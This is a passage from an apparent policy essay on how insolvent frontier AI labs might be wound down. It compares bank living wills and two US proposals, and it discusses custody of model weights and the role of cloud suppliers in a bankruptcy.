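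### Wind-down plans like those of banks

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest American banks have had to write "living wills", which explain how they could fail in an orderly way. Regulators can reject a weak plan, as they did with five of the eight biggest banks in 2016, and can restrict a bank that doesn't improve it.

Wind-down plans have a less encouraging record in real crises. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan three months before it collapsed, and regulators still covered all its deposits. In 2023, Switzerland had a plan for winding down Credit Suisse but instead arranged a sale to UBS with public guarantees, because officials feared that using the plan would spread the panic.

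Planning for a lab's failure would be easier in one respect, because a lab holds no deposits that customers can withdraw overnight. The plan could list every copy of the weights and who has access to them, name a custodian, and identify the hospitals and agencies that need continued service. It could also include contracts requiring cloud companies to keep supplying chips for 90 days and a procedure for cutting off AI agents that have access to customers' systems. Regulators could rehearse much of this while the lab was healthy, for instance by asking it to move a hospital to a substitute model.

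Banks' plans also depend on legal requirements and powers that don't apply to labs. Large banks must hold extra debt that regulators can turn into shares, and the federal deposit insurer can legally take over a failing bank. No agency has that power over a lab, so unless Congress changed the law, a lab's plan would not be binding once a bankruptcy judge took charge. Officials could still use the plan to identify what they needed to save, which would make it easier for them to refuse to save everything else.

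### The Open Markets Institute and the House resolution

The two most detailed proposals for letting AI companies fail agree on the main point and differ in what they add.

| | Open Markets Institute | Casar's House resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvent labs | Ordinary bankruptcy | Ordinary bankruptcy |
| Sales to large technology companies | Regulators should block them | The process should not concentrate market power further |
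| People to protect | Workers, retirees, utility customers and insurance policyholders | Workers and consumers, with priority for holders of pension and retirement funds |
| Executives | No specific penalty | Those who took excessive risks pay penalties and return their gains |

The resolution is better on personal responsibility, because executives who expected to lose what they had already earned would have less reason to gamble. But if priority for pension funds means paying them ahead of other creditors, it would conflict with the order of payment in bankruptcy law, which a nonbinding resolution can't change. The institute's report, by Matthew Scherer, focuses more on prevention. Scherer wants to stop companies from inflating one another's earnings through circular deals or hiding debt in shell companies, and to make large private firms publish accounts as listed ones do. Those rules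 would also show officials who would lose money if a lab failed.

Scherer also describes "speed bankruptcy", in which ownership of an insolvent firm passes immediately from shareholders to creditors. He recommends it for financial institutions, but it might also suit a frontier lab, which could fall behind its rivals during a long reorganization. The new owners would still need money for computing, and somebody would have to supervise the models during the transfer.

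Neither proposal assigns responsibility for a failed lab's weights, and both disfavor large buyers, which makes it harder to place the weights safely. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the few companies that could afford a frontier model and protect it. If regulators reject them as buyers, the court may have to choose between a weaker buyer and none. A public custodian would then be the safest choice until a suitable buyer appeared.

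The resolution opposes special federal help that keeps an insolvent AI company's business going or prevents its "orderly resolution". Its wording would allow some public money to guard the weights while a court sells the company, since that does neither. A public loan to keep training new models during the bankruptcy would be much harder to reconcile with the text, even if the old owners had lost everything.
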